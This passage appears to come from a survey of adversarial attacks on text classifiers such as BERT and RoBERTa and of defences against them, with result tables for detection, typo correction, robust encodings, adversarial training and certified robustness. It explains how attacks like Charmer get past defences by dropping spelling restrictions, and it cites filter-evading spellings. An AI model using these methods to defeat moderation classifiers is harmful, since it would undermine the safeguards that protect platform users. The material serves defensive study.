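In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier then labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier labelled the result positive with 99.9% confidence. FGWS detected the attack because confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points.

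The next table shows the share of successful attacks on RoBERTa that FGWS detected. DISP, an earlier detector, uses one BERT model to find suspicious words and another to replace them.

| Attack | FGWS, IMDB | DISP, IMDB | FGWS, SST-2 | DISP, SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random synonyms | 83.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| Most damaging synonyms | 92.0% | 87.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Genetic search | 81.5% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
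| PWWS | 76.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| False alarms | 9.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Both detectors do worse on SST-2, whose texts are much shorter. False alarms would also be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If one review in 100 contained a PWWS attack, FGWS would raise about 12 false alarms on IMDB for every attack it caught. FGWS can also repair texts. Its replacements raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the PWWS versions of the IMDB reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%.

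Mozes and colleagues didn't test FGWS on character swaps. A misspelling such as "econ0my" would count as rare, but FGWS would often fail to find a replacement, since WordNet has no synonyms for it and a table of word vectors may not contain it. Without a replacement, the prediction stays the same and FGWS doesn't flag the input. DISP is more general because its training also covers character edits, but the figures above are all for word-level attacks.

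An attacker who knows about FGWS could limit replacements to words as frequent as the originals. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that it made the attacks much weaker, because few candidates remained.

### When the attacker breaks the rules

The results for typo correction and robust encodings depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues identified five restrictions in the earlier tests and ran Charmer against both defences, first with all five and then without each one in turn. The table gives Charmer's success rate on SST-2 reviews.

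| Restriction removed | Typo corrector | Robust encodings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Change each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words of under four characters alone | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| Keep the last character of a word | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first character of a word | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

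The 0.96% is close to Jones and colleagues' result. Their limited search changed the prediction for about 1.2% of the SST-2 reviews that their system had classified correctly, and the exhaustive check changed it for about 2.9%. Their guarantee covers only the typos they listed.

A likely reason for the jump to 98.1% is that robust encodings replace any string that isn't a listed typo of a word with BERT's mask symbol. The dollar sign keeps "Char$ming" off the list, so it becomes a mask and the classifier loses the word. An attacker can therefore blank out whichever words matter most. Changing the first letter can have the same effect.

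A program could undo some of these changes by deleting symbols inside words before encoding them, which would turn "char$ming" back into "charming". But "%harming", in which the symbol replaces a letter, would become "harming", a real word with the opposite sentiment. If the defence also covers changes to the first letter, "mood", "food", "good" and "wood" all share typos. To keep the guarantee, the encoder would have to merge their clusters, and BERT could no longer distinguish between them. A defence against a wider family of typos therefore loses more accuracy on ordinary text.

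The typo corrector looks weaker as attacks get stronger, even when the attacker leaves the first and last letters alone. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests with the corrector, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two. Jones and colleagues lowered it to 53.2% by allowing an edit in every word. Charmer, with up to ten edits and all five restrictions, lowered it to about 26%. The setups differ slightly, but the trend suggests that the early tests overestimated the defence because their attacks were weak. Without the restrictions, Charmer needed fewer edits per review against BERT with the corrector (1.28) than against BERT without any defence (1.47).

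The restrictions are meant to keep words readable. They come from research which found that people can understand words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. In Pruthi and colleagues' small human test, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that an attacker can sacrifice one word if the sentence as a whole still means the same. People who try to evade filters also don't follow these restrictions. Roblox's example "5tärtālk" changes the first letter and uses characters outside the English alphabet.

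A large language model could be a more flexible corrector, since it doesn't rely on fixed first and last letters and would probably recognise "%harming" from context. It would have to handle the same sensitivity problem, though, so a fair test would attack the corrector and the classifier together. Running the language model on every message would also take far more computation than running the classifier.

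### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their original labels to the training data, so that the classifier learns to ignore the edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this for their character-level news classifier. To save time, they computed one gradient per training text and made all the best-scoring swaps at once, changing 20% of the characters. They compared this with training on random character swaps and with adding small amounts of harmful noise to the character embeddings.

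| Training | Errors on unaltered news | HotFlip's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Swaps chosen by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's swaps helped most and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary text. But the attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the articles. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that the final test used a beam search, which is a stronger attack than the quick version used in training.

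Embedding noise is convenient because nobody has to generate misspelled texts. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a similar method for recognising names and other entities, in which training includes input changes optimised to raise the model's loss.

Studies conflict on whether adversarial training protects BERT. Liu and colleagues found that training BERT on CWBA texts raised its accuracy under attack on AG News from 3.2% to 60.3%. If accuracy on unaltered text stayed at about 95%, CWBA's success rate fell from 97% to about 37%. Accuracy under DeepWordBug's attack also rose after adversarial training, from 23.7% to 57.9%. But Pruthi and colleagues found almost no benefit on film reviews. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 47.0% after one edit and lowered it from 24.6% to 20.2% after two.

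One likely reason for the difference is that Pruthi and colleagues' attacker tries every allowed edit, while CWBA and DeepWordBug test only a few of the possible misspellings. A classifier can learn to resist the edits that a limited search usually finds and still fail on others. Pruthi and colleagues also observed that their models didn't generalise to attacks on words that weren't misspelled in the training data.

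Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of attack helps against the other. They trained BERT on SST-2 against either Charmer, limited to one edit, or TextGrad, which replaces words. The training objective rewards correct answers on the original texts and penalises predictions that change when the attack alters the text. They then attacked the models with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and with TextFooler.

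| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Charmer's success rate | TextFooler's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits made them much less successful but did nothing against word replacements. This is plausible, because recognising "%harming" as "charming" doesn't help a classifier that misjudges "cutie". Training on word replacements helped against TextFooler but lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 11 points.

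Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that word-level training makes a model more vulnerable to character edits. The evidence is weak, since the attack success rate rose by only 3.3 points, less than the standard deviation of 4.9 points between training runs. The drop from 64.0% to 20.3% is much clearer, but it applies to a single edit, and Charmer normally makes more edits if the first fails.

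### Guarantees for any edit

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Researchers have recently tried to prove that no attack within a given edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, can change the label. *CERT-ED* (2024) presents one such method for text classifiers. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents another, LipsLev, which limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's output. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant.

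Suppose one edit can change the correct label's lead over the next label by at most 1. A text with a lead of 2.4 then keeps its label after any two edits, whichever characters the attacker chooses. Three edits could reduce the lead to −0.6, so the guarantee covers only two. LipsLev trains classifiers to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the guaranteed number of edits can be calculated from a single run. The researchers report that this is about 10,000 times faster than existing methods.

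On AG News, LipsLev guaranteed the correct label for 38.8% of articles after one edit and 13.9% after two. These are lower bounds, so the classifier may also resist attacks on some other articles. But the method works for convolutional networks, which are simpler than BERT. Charmer also averages 3.7 edits when it attacks BERT on the same collection.

Robust encodings work with BERT and allow a typo in every word, but only typos from a fixed list. LipsLev isn't limited to typical typing errors, but its published guarantees cover at most two edits. Neither covers a spelling like "5tärtālk", which has at least three changed letters and contains unfamiliar characters.
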